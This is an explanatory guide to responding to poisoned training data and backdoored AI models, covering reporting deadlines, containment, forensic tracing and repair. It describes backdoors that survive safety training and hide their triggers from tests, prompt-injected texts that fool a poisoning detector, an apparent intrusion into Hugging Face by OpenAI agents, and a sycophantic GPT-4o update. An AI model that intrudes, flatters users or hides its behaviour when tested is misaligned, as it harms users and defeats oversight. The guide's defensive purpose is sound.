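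GDPR covers the alteration of personal data as well as its theft. If an intruder changes patient records in a hospital's retrieval index, the hospital may have to report a breach even if nobody copied them. A cloud provider that handles the records on the hospital's behalf must tell the hospital without undue delay. Poisoned public web pages in a training set wouldn't normally alter anyone's personal data.

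The European Commission has proposed changing the rules for these reports. According to Prighter's *Digital Omnibus*, the GDPR deadline would become 96 hours and apply only to breaches likely to pose a high risk to people. Companies could also use one EU entry point for reports required by several laws. Telefónica points out that the proposal does not yet include AI incident reports, so an AI provider could still need a separate process for them.

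Article 73 of the AI Act requires a report only after serious harm, such as a death, lasting disruption to critical infrastructure or an infringement of rights that EU law protects, so it doesn't cover a backdoor that nobody has triggered. The duty applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it should take effect in December 2027, when the postponed rules for those systems begin. The European Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. If the same company developed both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model inside it, the report will go to the AI Office under the amendments described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

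The voluntary EU code may apply sooner, because it treats a serious cybersecurity breach as an incident in its own right. An intruder who overwrites a checkpoint has probably committed such a breach. It is less clear whether publishing false web pages and waiting for a developer to collect them counts as a breach.

The two state laws cover developers whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and New York's applies only to the larger ones. California requires developers to report unauthorised changes to a model's parameters only if they lead to death or bodily injury, although it also requires reports of other dangers, such as certain kinds of deception by a model. New York amended its law to follow California's closely. A developer that found a serious backdoor in a frontier model before anyone used it could therefore have no duty to report it in either state.

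CoSAI defines a breach more broadly, as any attack on a model's confidentiality, integrity or accessibility. That is a sensible internal rule, but a provider that used it to decide what the law requires would often be wrong.

### Why a one-hour deadline can take days

FedRAMP is replacing an older, stricter reporting trigger. Under FedRAMP (2021), providers must report a suspected incident within one hour of their security or IT team identifying it. A first failure to do so leads to a corrective action plan, and a second can lead to suspension. The new rules are optional until 1 January 2027 for providers on the older certification route, Rev5. Providers that already hold a Rev5 certification then have a grace period until 1 June.

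Under the new rules, the time limit for reporting starts only after the provider has evaluated the incident and concluded that it must report it. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* (2026) acknowledges that this may be hours or days into a response. Providers must evaluate incidents promptly, but FedRAMP says that regularly waiting days is not a violation. Agencies may, however, reconsider using such a service. An agency that reads "one hour" in the rules could easily expect a warning much sooner than it will get one.

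FedRAMP requires the provider to report the whole timeline, including when it detected the incident and when it finished evaluating it, so a long delay is visible afterwards. The provider can skip the impact rating, but then it must meet the deadlines for the highest rating.

In NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. FedRAMP addresses this concern by asking only for the information available at the time of the first report. This works if authorities accept that early reports contain mistakes. If they punish every correction, lawyers will delay the first report until the investigation is nearly over.

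The forum also warns against rules that let voluntary information sharing accidentally trigger a duty to report. An engineer who warns other developers about a poisoned website may create evidence of when their own company became aware of it. The provider should still send the warning, but it needs to tell the lawyer on duty.

Government forms may not suit poisoning either. The categories on CISA's new form, as Mascellino lists them, are malware, hacking, social engineering and insider threats. Poisoned documents on a public website fit none of these well. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. FedRAMP no longer expects cloud providers to report incidents to CISA on an agency's behalf, because only the agency knows how much the damage affects its work.

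### The invented provider's first night

Suppose the invented provider has European customers and falls under NIS2. One of the 31 affected customer models belongs to a US agency, whose contract treats the model as federal customer data, and another belongs to a European bank. The provider has a Class C certification and has already adopted FedRAMP's new rules. Its own model is too small for the frontier rules to apply.

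| Hour | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Day 49, 22:00 | The engineer on duty finds the strange documents, saves copies and opens an incident record |
| 0.25 | 22:15 | The engineer declares a suspected incident, pauses training and blocks the next release |
| 0.5 | 22:30 | The duty commander grades the incident as high, stops new fine-tuning from the seven releases, and calls the security team, the lawyer and the head of operations |
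| 0.75 | 22:45 | The head of operations hasn't answered, so the deputy takes over |
| 2 | Day 50, 00:00 | The deputy records a decision to test the releases overnight and to reconsider withdrawal at 07:00, or sooner if a test fails |
| 6 | 04:00 | Engineers finish the list of 31 models; the provider sends the first customer notice and phones the customers' night contacts |
| 9 | 07:00 | A test reproduces hidden behaviour, and the source records suggest that someone planted the documents; the provider concludes that it must report, and the deputy decides which releases to withdraw |
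| 10 | 08:00 | FedRAMP's deadline for the initial report; further reports follow every 6 hours |
| 12 | 10:00 | The provider sends customers the update it promised |
| 33 | Day 51, 07:00 | NIS2 deadline for the early warning |
| 81 | Day 53, 07:00 | NIS2 deadline for the fuller notification |
| – | About day 83 | NIS2 final report, or a progress report if the response is still under way |
| – | 6 hours after recovery is complete | FedRAMP final report |

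The provider's legal reporting deadlines run from hour 9, when it has enough evidence to conclude that the incident is reportable. If it had left the tests until Monday, the deadlines would have been later, and customers would have kept using the releases. The provider should record when it first suspected an incident as well as when it reached its conclusion, because a regulator may ask why the assessment took so long.

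The bank has less time than the provider. If it becomes aware of the incident from the 04:00 notice and classifies it as major, it must make its first report within four hours of classifying it and no later than 04:00 on day 51. Well before then, it needs the provider to tell it which release was affected and the relevant dates. The provider must also check whether the incident altered personal data. If it did, the customers who control that data have their own 72-hour GDPR deadline.

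### What to tell customers before the cause is known

A first notice should separate what the provider has observed from what it suspects, and tell customers what to do in the meantime. The 04:00 notice might read:

> We are investigating a possible integrity problem in the model releases published from day 7 to day 49. We have found unusual documents in their training data. We do not yet know whether the documents changed the models' behaviour, or whether someone planted them. Your model was built from one of these releases, and we have not yet tested it. Please do not start new fine-tuning from these releases, and keep your logs. Until you hear from us, please have a person check any answer that could affect someone's health, move money or run a command. We will write again by 10:00, even if we have nothing new. If you have seen answers you cannot explain, please send us the prompt, the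 answer, the time and the model version.

The notice doesn't quote the documents or any suspected trigger, since an attacker might read it and customers could pass the trigger on. The agency and the bank receive more detail through their secure contacts.

Several common phrases are risky at this stage because they can turn out to be false or give customers the wrong idea:

| Risky wording | Why | Safer wording |
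|---|---|---|
| "We have no evidence that your model is affected." | Nobody may have looked for any | "We have not yet tested your model." |
| "Hackers attacked our systems." | The cause may be an accident, or documents on a public website | "We have found documents that we cannot yet explain." |
| "Your data is safe." | The investigation may not have covered customers' data | "We are checking whether this affects data you store with us." |
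| "We have fixed the problem." | Deleting documents doesn't repair a trained model | "We have stopped using these documents. Existing releases may still be affected." |

Once tests confirm the hidden behaviour, the provider can say so and list the releases where it found the behaviour. It should explicitly correct earlier notices, because customers may have acted on them. FedRAMP's 2021 procedure requires the final report to describe what happened, the root cause, the response, the lessons and the changes still needed. Customers need most of this information and a clear statement of which models the provider has and has not tested.

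## Containing the incident and tracing what it reached

By 07:00 on day 50, the invented provider has reproduced the hidden behaviour, and the deputy head of operations has to decide what to switch off. Pausing training, blocking the next release and stopping new fine-tuning kept the problem from growing overnight, but these steps don't protect customers already using one of the seven affected releases. The deputy also needs to know which documents caused the behaviour and what else they reached. Otherwise the provider may move customers to another poisoned release or miss some affected customers.

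### What each step costs and leaves exposed

CoSAI groups containment options by type of system. For a service with a retrieval index, one option is to quarantine a data source. The table below adds assumed costs and times for the invented provider.

| Where the corruption is | Step | Cost | Takes effect in | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming data | Stop all ingestion | The dataset gets out of date | Minutes | Everything already collected |
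| Incoming data | Quarantine one source | Loss of that source's good documents | Minutes | The attacker's other sources, and models already trained |
| Training data | Pause training | About $2,000 an hour in idle processors | Minutes | Every release already in use |
| Retrieval index | Freeze the index | Answers miss new information | Minutes | False documents already in the index |
| Retrieval index | Hide suspect documents or switch to an older copy | Missing or outdated answers | Up to an hour | False documents that nobody suspects |
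| Agent memory | Clear the memory | Users lose saved work and preferences | Minutes | The source of the false entry, and actions already taken |
| System prompt or setting | Restore the last approved version | Loss of recent legitimate changes | Minutes | The account that made the change |
| Overwritten checkpoint | Load a copy whose hash matches | A short interruption | Up to an hour | The intruder's access, and copies customers downloaded |
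| Poisoned model | Pin customers to an older release | Loss of updates, and new testing for customers | Hours | Models that customers fine-tuned from affected releases |
| Poisoned model | Withdraw the release | An outage if there is no replacement | Minutes | Downloaded copies and fine-tuned models |

Some of these steps don't fully contain the incident on their own. Freezing an index blocks new documents, but the service keeps retrieving the false ones already in it, so staff also need to hide those or restore an older copy. Clearing an agent's memory removes a false entry, but the entry will return the next day if it came from a web page the agent reads every morning.

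Temporary restrictions can give responders more time while a model stays in use. CoSAI's suggestions include emergency prompt filters, limits on the number of requests and, for a simple chatbot, a lower temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. Lowering the temperature is a poor defence against a backdoor because it makes the model pick its most likely output more consistently, and once the trigger appears, that may well be the attacker's output. A filter blocks only the triggers that staff already know. Disabling an agent's tools is more dependable because it limits the harm whatever the trigger is. An agent like the ones Hu and colleagues poisoned could still write the attacker's command but could not run it.

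If the invented provider has kept the day-0 release, the deputy can withdraw all seven affected releases and pin customers of the standard service to the day-0 version, though they may lose later security fixes. If the provider has deleted it, the deputy has to choose between an outage and restricted use of a model with a known backdoor.

Pinning doesn't help the 31 customers with affected fine-tuned models, because their models already contain whatever the affected releases learned. The deputy should decide case by case whether to suspend these models. A model that advises nurses on doses should be suspended at once, while one that drafts product descriptions could keep running if a person checks the text. The contract should already state whether the provider may suspend a customer's model without asking.

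### Copying the evidence first

CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment, including copies of the model's parameters and retrieval index. Investigators may need the exact files that produced the bad behaviour, and an engineer can accidentally destroy them in minutes by rebuilding the index or overwriting a checkpoint during retraining.

Staff should copy:

- the exact prompt, settings, retrieved passages and raw answer for each reported failure
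- the affected checkpoints and the last release believed to be clean
- the training data, with its source records and the training code
- the retrieval index and any agent memory
- system prompts, tool descriptions and configuration files
- access, network and database logs, going back to before the corruption may have begun

They should hash each copy, record who made it and who has handled it since, and store it where the accounts under investigation have no write access. The logs need particular attention because the documents at the invented provider arrived 49 days before anyone noticed them, so logs from the past week would not cover their arrival.

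At an assumed 1 gigabyte per second, copying a 140-gigabyte release takes 140 seconds, and copying all seven takes about 16 minutes. A 10-terabyte dataset would take nearly three hours. Many storage systems can instead take a snapshot, which preserves the current contents within seconds without duplicating them. Staff can make the full copy later.

Most containment steps don't destroy evidence. Staff can immediately block requests to a model, hide a document or pause a training run (if the software saves the run's state first), and copy the evidence afterwards. They need to copy it before any step that would destroy it, such as clearing memory, deleting documents or restarting a server that holds unsaved data.

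Harm to users justifies destroying data before copying it only when the harm is happening now and no reversible step would stop it in time. Suppose an agent with a poisoned memory is sending fraudulent payments of $5,000 a minute, and copying the memory takes 20 minutes, so waiting would cost $100,000. Staff should first try to cut off the agent's access to payments, which preserves the memory. If nobody can do that quickly, they should wipe the memory and record what they destroyed, when and why. If someone's life is in danger, staff should act without first calculating the cost of waiting.

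### When the suspect may be a colleague

Evidence is especially vulnerable if the person who caused the incident still works at the company. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and publicly confirmed the dismissal that October (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). In a statement quoted in Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*, ByteDance said the intern had interfered with the training tasks of a research project in its commercial technology team. The company denied that the interference had affected its commercial operations or large language models, or had caused more than $10 million in damage, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training*.

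According to the trade publication People Matters, ByteDance accused the intern of altering colleagues' model parameters, adding random delays to training, ending training sessions and planting code in checkpoints that gave unauthorised access. It also alleged that he attended troubleshooting meetings under false pretences and used what he learned to refine the sabotage. ByteDance says it discovered this after disruptions to training prompted an internal review. The intern repeatedly denied wrongdoing. ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology, and a Beijing court accepted the case, according to South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*.

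These are one side's allegations, but a provider can still prepare for this kind of sabotage. Random delays and failed sessions look like ordinary faults, so a team would naturally ask everyone who works on the system to help. Until staff have ruled out sabotage, a small group should hold the evidence and discuss it on a separate channel. People with access to the affected system can answer questions without seeing the whole investigation. The provider can also suspend the entire team's write access for a few hours, which contains the incident without accusing anyone.

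Staff should finish the hash checks from triage before they start tracing data, because searching the training data would waste time if someone altered the parameters directly.

### Tracing backwards from a bad answer

Backward tracing starts with a model's bad behaviour and looks for the data that caused it. If the model's answer contains a strange phrase, or staff know the trigger, they should first search the training text for that phrase or trigger. This search may miss poisoned examples, because a careful attacker may have varied the wording and the examples may look nothing like the answer.

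Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, introduced a way to trace poisoning in classifiers, models that sort inputs such as images into categories. Earlier methods tried to measure each example's contribution, which is difficult because a poisoning attack usually depends on many examples that each do very little. Shan and colleagues instead rule out innocent data in large groups:

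1. The investigator supplies the exact input that the model got wrong and the wrong answer.
2. For each training example, the software estimates how the model's final layer would change if the model had learned nothing from that example. Poisoned examples tend to produce similar changes.
3. The software splits the examples into two groups according to these changes.
4. It makes a temporary version of the model that has approximately unlearned one group, by training it to give every category equal probability on those examples while keeping its answers on the rest.
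5. It gives this version the original input. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the group is innocent and the software sets it aside.
6. It splits the remaining examples and repeats the process until it can't rule out any more.

Step 5 compares the model's loss on the wrong answer, which is low when the model is confident in it. A group is innocent if:

**loss of the original model ≥ loss of the model without the group**

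In one image experiment, the model's original loss on the attacker's answer was 0.09, or about 91% confidence in that answer. Unlearning a clean group of data reduced the loss to 0.02, or about 98% confidence, because poison then made up a larger share of the remaining data. Unlearning a poisoned group raised the loss to 6.91, or about 0.1% confidence.

In tests on six types of attack against image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the examples the software flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. The largest test, on 2.6 million face images, took about three and a half hours on one graphics processor. Disguising the poison as ordinary data mostly weakened the attack. In one test, disguise cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, and 95.9% of the examples the software flagged were still poisoned.

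The method needs the model, the training process, all the training data and the exact input, so it depends on what staff copied. It also traces only the attack that produced the reported answer. If a second attacker has poisoned the same model for a different purpose, someone has to notice that attack separately. The default backdoor tests were much easier than the invented provider's case, because they used training data that was 10% poisoned, while only 0.005% of the provider's new documents were poisoned.

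### Language models are harder to trace

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made a related approach fast enough for a large fine-tuning dataset. Their software calculates each example's gradient, the change that training on it would make to the model, and compares it with the gradients of harmful answers. They used only the last four blocks of the network, which let them process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors.

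The method's accuracy varied a lot between models. Reddy and colleagues tested it on two models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code, checking whether it ranked the insecure examples above closely matched secure ones. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time on one model but only 60.4% of the time on the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

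Even the better result would leave the invented provider with far too many suspect documents. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half of the 250 poisoned documents would also flag about 300,000 clean ones. At the lower accuracy, it would flag about 1.8 million clean ones. The method is better suited to filtering a dataset in bulk than to identifying individual poisoned documents.

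*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports a direct test on backdoors, using a method that traces behaviour through a model's internal representations. The researchers poisoned 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples so that a short trigger changed the sentiment of the answer. Their method identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. The invented provider has the same number of poisoned documents as that test, 250, but they are hidden among a thousand times as many documents.

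*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for tracing a bad code completion to poisoned training files. It needs only the fine-tuning data and the reported completion, so a provider can use it even without having stored gradients during training. A language model first describes what is unsafe in the completion. A search tool then finds training files containing similar code, even if the attacker has changed the names in it, and a language model judges whether each file does the same unsafe thing. Gao and colleagues tested the method on ten attacks, most of which hid 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean files, and report high accuracy and few false identifications.

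The last step identifies files that resemble the bad output, not necessarily the files that caused it. A file containing a programmer's honest mistake could also resemble it. Gao and colleagues also assume that the model was clean before fine-tuning, which is false for the invented provider's 31 customers. A customer that traced a backdoor through its own fine-tuning data might find nothing, or blame harmless examples, when the cause was in the provider's release that it had fine-tuned.

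Users may report only a few bad answers, so it also matters how many an investigator needs to trace the cause. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method that can start from a single affected example. In the paper's tests, retraining without the data the method identified removed several kinds of poisoning.

Researchers disagree about how much an incomplete trace matters. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) warns that poison missed by investigators can bring the trigger back even after full retraining. But when Shan and colleagues removed the poison their software had missed in one experiment and ran the attack again, its success rate fell by only 0.08%. Removing the same amount of randomly chosen poison cut it by 1.02%, so the software had missed mainly the weakest examples. A team that finds half the poison by luck may leave the strongest half behind. At 96.8% recall, the invented provider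 would miss about eight of its 250 documents. Those eight might be harmless, but the provider would have to test a retrained model to find out.

### Tracing a retrieved falsehood

Tracing is easier when the corruption is in a retrieval index. The service looks up documents each time it answers a question, so investigators can repeat the question with different documents and see how the answer changes. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents RAGForensics, the first system for this purpose. It starts when a user reports a wrong answer through a feedback button.

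In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found a serious weakness in that system, which uses a language model to identify poisoned texts. Some attackers mislead the model by putting instructions in their texts. Under one such attack, the system missed 79% of the poisoned texts in one collection and 87% in another. CoSAI warns that AI tools used in an investigation can become targets, and recommends running them in isolation. Isolation protects other systems, but it wouldn't have corrected these errors.

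Zhang and colleagues' own method, RAGOrigin, works in three stages:

1. It ranks the documents by similarity to the user's question and gives them to the model five at a time. It stops when at least half of the batches tested no longer produce the wrong answer, which usually leaves a few dozen suspects.
2. It scores each suspect on its similarity to the question, how well the text predicts the question, and how strongly it leads a model towards the wrong answer.
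3. It averages the three scores and splits the suspects into two groups. The higher-scoring group is treated as poisoned.

In the main tests, on five collections of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts, the method wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean texts under suspicion and missed at most about 1% of the poisoned texts. A trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004. After the researchers removed the flagged texts, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. These error rates are low enough for a provider to hide flagged documents automatically while a person reviews them.

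Each trace covers only one question, though. If an attacker planted false answers to 50 questions, tracing the first report would leave the other 49 in place. Staff should use the source records to find everything else the same account or website contributed.

| Source | What it traces | Share of poison in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | Training data of classifiers | 10% in the default backdoor tests | At least 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall |
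| Reddy and colleagues | Fine-tuning data of language models | Half insecure code, half secure | Correct ranking 60.4% or 86.5% of the time |
| *Where Did It Go Wrong?* | Fine-tuning data of language models | 5% | Nearly 100% precision |
| Gao and colleagues | Fine-tuning data of code models | About 0.025% for most attacks | High accuracy across ten attacks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Retrieval indexes | Less than 0.0002% per question | About 1% missed, at most 3% of clean suspects flagged |

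None of these tests involved finding 250 documents in the pretraining data of a large language model. To find them, the invented provider has to rely mostly on searching the text, checking sources and reviewing suspicious documents by hand.

### Tracing forwards from a bad source

Forward tracing starts with corrupted data and follows the lineage records to everything built from it. Engineers can do this without knowing the trigger or proving that the data did any harm. The invented provider's engineers could therefore finish it at 04:00, three hours before anyone reproduced the hidden behaviour.

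They begin with the website that published the documents. The source records show that all 250 arrived on day 0, after that day's release, so every dataset from then on contains them. The training records show that seven releases used those datasets. Finally, the registry lists the customer models built from each release and the deployments (running copies) of each model:

| Release | Customer models | Deployments |
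|---|---|---|
| Day 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Day 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Day 21 | 5 | 11 |
| Day 28 | 4 | 7 |
| Day 35 | 6 | 10 |
| Day 42 | 6 | 9 |
| Day 49 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **31** | **52** |

The other nine customer models came from earlier releases, so their owners can keep using them. The 31 models were exposed, but only testing can show whether any of them misbehaves. Engineers should first test the models with the most dangerous uses, such as medical advice and agents that can run commands, whichever release they came from.

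The engineers also need to know how the provider trains its weekly releases. If each one starts from the previous week's checkpoint, a release can inherit the backdoor even after someone deletes the documents from the dataset. The trace therefore has to follow links between releases as well as from data to releases. It should also include models that customers trained on an affected model's answers, although a registry is unlikely to list them. Ordinary answers seldom contain a trigger, so these models are less likely to inherit a backdoor, but they could inherit a bias towards one product.

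### When the lineage has a gap

Suppose five of the 40 customer models have no base release in the registry. Three of them actually came from affected releases and two from earlier ones, but the engineers can't see this. The result depends on how they treat the blank entries:

| Treatment of blank entries | Models contained | Affected models missed | Sound models contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume they are unaffected | 28 | 3 | 0 |
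| Assume they are affected | 33 | 0 | 2 |
| Assume they are affected unless they predate day 7 | 32 | 0 | 1 |

The third row assumes that a customer made one of the two sound models on day 4, before any affected release existed. Treating blanks as affected is usually better, since two customers briefly lose a sound model but none unknowingly keeps a poisoned one. Engineers can then narrow the list using billing records and logs of who accessed each release. They can also compare an unidentified model's parameters with those of each stored release, because fine-tuning often changes parameters only slightly. This comparison works only if the provider still has the releases, and with 30-day retention it has already deleted those from days 7 and 14.

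A gap at the source end can be worse. Suppose 20 more poisoned documents came through a data supplier on day −5, and nobody recorded which website they came from. A trace that starts from the known website won't find them. The day-0 release, to which the deputy has just pinned customers, was trained on them. Twenty documents may be too few to create a backdoor, but the provider can no longer call that release clean. The engineers should therefore search older data for similar documents before choosing a safe release, and test that release with the inputs that triggered the behaviour.

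### What Hugging Face checked and told its users

A platform that hosts other people's models has a larger forward trace, because one intrusion could affect many models and everyone who downloads them. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Hugging Face published its first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, while still investigating.

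The company reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the platform), and had verified that its container images and published software packages were clean. It was still assessing whether the incident had affected customer or partner data, and promised to directly contact anyone affected.

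"Verified clean" is a stronger finding than "no evidence of tampering" because it implies that staff checked the packages against something. "No evidence of tampering" could describe anything from a full comparison of files to a search of the logs. The notice doesn't explain how staff checked the models and datasets, so a customer couldn't judge how thorough the check was.

According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company later found no unauthorised commit (a recorded change to a repository), workflow change, container image or package that had shipped through its software supply chain. It also found no database writes from the servers it examined. The article points out that these findings have limits. For instance, finding no unauthorised package doesn't show that the intruder lacked the access to publish one.

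Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and work out what the intruder had reached. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials touched and separated real damage from decoys, in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model on its own computers, which also kept the attacker's data and stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident.

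The company rebuilt the compromised servers, revoked the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It recommended that users replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for programs, and review recent activity on their accounts. The review matters because a change made with a stolen token looks like the owner's own, so the platform may not detect that it was unauthorised. A user who had recorded a model's hash before the intrusion could also compare it with the current file's hash to check for changes, without relying on the company's investigation.

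## Removing corrupted data and restoring the service

On day 50, the hypothetical provider moves customers of its standard service to the day-0 release, which it still has. This does not fix the poisoned training data or the 31 fine-tuned models, so staff must choose a repair. The table lists six options, roughly from most to least certain to work.

| Repair | What staff need to know | Time | How it can fail |
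|---|---|---|---|
| Delete false documents and rebuild the index | Which documents are false, or when they arrived | Hours | The same source adds them again |
| Return to a clean checkpoint | When the corruption began | Hours to a day | Other poison arrived earlier |
| Retrain from clean data | Nearly all of the bad data | Days to months | Missed documents teach the backdoor again |
| Unlearn selected data | All or some of the bad data, depending on the method | Minutes to days | The influence remains, or the model gets worse |
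| Fine-tune the behaviour away | Ideally the trigger | Hours to days | The backdoor is weaker or better hidden, but still there |
| Filter outputs | What a bad output looks like | Minutes | The filter misses unfamiliar outputs |

Retraining costs far more than the rest, so most of the research is about whether something cheaper will do.

### Rebuilding an index

A corrupted retrieval index is the easiest to repair. CoSAI advises removing the poisoned data and reconstructing the embeddings. Rebuilding the index is safer than deleting entries one by one, since the service may also hold a false document in a cache, a summary or an agent's memory. Staff start from the source documents, leave out the bad ones, compute new embeddings, switch to the new index and clear any stored answers.

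Processing 5 million documents of 500 tokens each, or 2.5 billion tokens in total, costs $50 at an assumed price of 2 cents per million tokens. Staff should block the source of the corrupted data before this processing starts, and repeat the questions that produced the wrong answers after it finishes.

### Going back to an earlier model

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The case is well documented, though it involved no attacker. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Staff watched the feedback over the weekend and were sure by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began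 returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together made the model flatter users more. One of them was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Users gave the ratings honestly, so this was a data integrity incident but not data poisoning.

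Automated tests and a small user trial had both looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI's rollback worked because staff noticed the problem within days and the previous version predated it. A backdoor may go unnoticed for longer, and the previous version may already contain it. A rollback also doesn't fix the training process, so the problem could have returned if OpenAI had trained its next model with the same mix of rewards.

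### Retraining with some of the poison still there

Retraining removes what the model learned from bad data if staff have found that data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when staff find only some of it. The researchers poisoned 1% of the training images for several image classifiers, so that a small white patch made a classifier choose the wrong category. They then removed between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images, to represent the share a developer had found, and retrained the classifiers from scratch.

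On a dataset with 500 poisoned images, retraining did not help until the developer had found at least 80% of them, because the model could relearn the backdoor from the hundred or so that remained. In a second test, the researchers swapped labels between two categories, such as cats and dogs, which could easily happen by accident. Retraining helped steadily more as the developer found more of these errors. A partial clean-up therefore helps much more after a labelling mistake than after a backdoor attack.

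For the invented provider, 80% would be 200 of the 250 poisoned documents, but the number left behind is probably a better guide than the percentage. In the study by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few to reliably plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, so the provider might succeed if it found more than 150 and left fewer than 100. Other backdoors may need fewer documents.

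The provider can also delete far more documents than it has confirmed to be poisoned. If it retrains without everything the detector in the earlier example flagged, it loses 1% of its new data and only about 12 poisoned documents remain.

### Unlearning

Machine unlearning methods are intended to remove the influence of chosen training data without retraining the model from scratch. Researchers developed many of them to help companies comply with privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. Developers can also use them to try to remove the influence of poisoned data from a model.

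*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods. None reliably matched retraining without the poisoned examples, even though each method received a complete list of those examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. The tests used ResNet-18, an image classifier, and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned to judge film reviews. In most tests, 1.5% of the training data was poisoned. Some attacks changed the answer for particular inputs or trigger words, and others lowered accuracy in general.

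An attack with 1,250 poisoned images cut the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on only the clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. The same method usually failed against attacks on particular inputs, but the model's overall accuracy stayed competitive, so a provider that checked only accuracy would have thought both repairs had worked. Two other methods reduced the classifier to random guessing among ten categories.

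Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations and support them with experiments on simpler models. Poisoned examples shift a model's parameters further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the shift takes more steps than a small compute budget allows. They also seem to move the parameters in directions that training on clean data hardly affects.

The researchers also found a problem with the usual way of checking unlearning. Most of the methods did well on a standard privacy test, which checks whether the model still treats an example as one it has seen. The researchers then added random noise to some training examples, used each method to unlearn them, and checked whether the model still carried a statistical trace of that noise. None of the methods fully removed it. A provider buying an unlearning tool should ask the vendor which kind of test it used.

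Goel and colleagues got better results with selective synaptic dampening, which finds parameters that matter much more to the known bad examples than to the rest of the data and shrinks them. It removed the white-patch backdoor when the developer had found only 10% of the poisoned images. However, it lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points on one dataset and failed to remove the effect of swapped labels. Goel and colleagues found that the backdoor depended heavily on a few parameters, while the effect of the swapped labels was spread across more of them. Schoepf and Foster later refined the method and cut the average loss of accuracy in their tests from 5.68% to 1.41%.

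These results are two years old, and the models were small even then. Later work has only partly improved on them. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, again found that success against poisoning varied a lot with the type of attack and the setting, even when all the poisoned data had been identified. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) describes existing methods as getting rapidly worse when developers have found less than 80% of the bad data.

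The results are more encouraging for language models fine-tuned for a single task. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) presents a defence for models that summarise text. The method finds the training examples that most influenced the bad behaviour, then trains the model in reverse on them to make it less likely to produce what they taught. Across nine models and six datasets, 92.6% of the flagged examples were poisoned, and the models recovered 85.3% of their normal behaviour. A round of unlearning took minutes, compared with several hours for retraining. An 85% recovery is useful if the poisoning makes summaries copy too much of the original text, but a backdoor that leaks passwords would need a much more complete fix.

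### Training the behaviour away

Staff can try to change the model's behavior directly instead of removing the influence of particular documents. This approach is attractive when tracing has failed because it doesn't require a list of bad data.

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately built models with backdoors, which they called "sleeper agents". According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from people's judgements, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

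*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compared five repairs on two newer models with about 4 billion parameters each. Its six backdoors made the models insult the user, refuse ordinary requests or insert a secret key into code. Before any repair, the attacks worked on about 99% of prompts that contained the trigger.

| Repair | Does it need the trigger? | Attacks still working, first model | Attacks still working, second model |
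|---|---|---|---|
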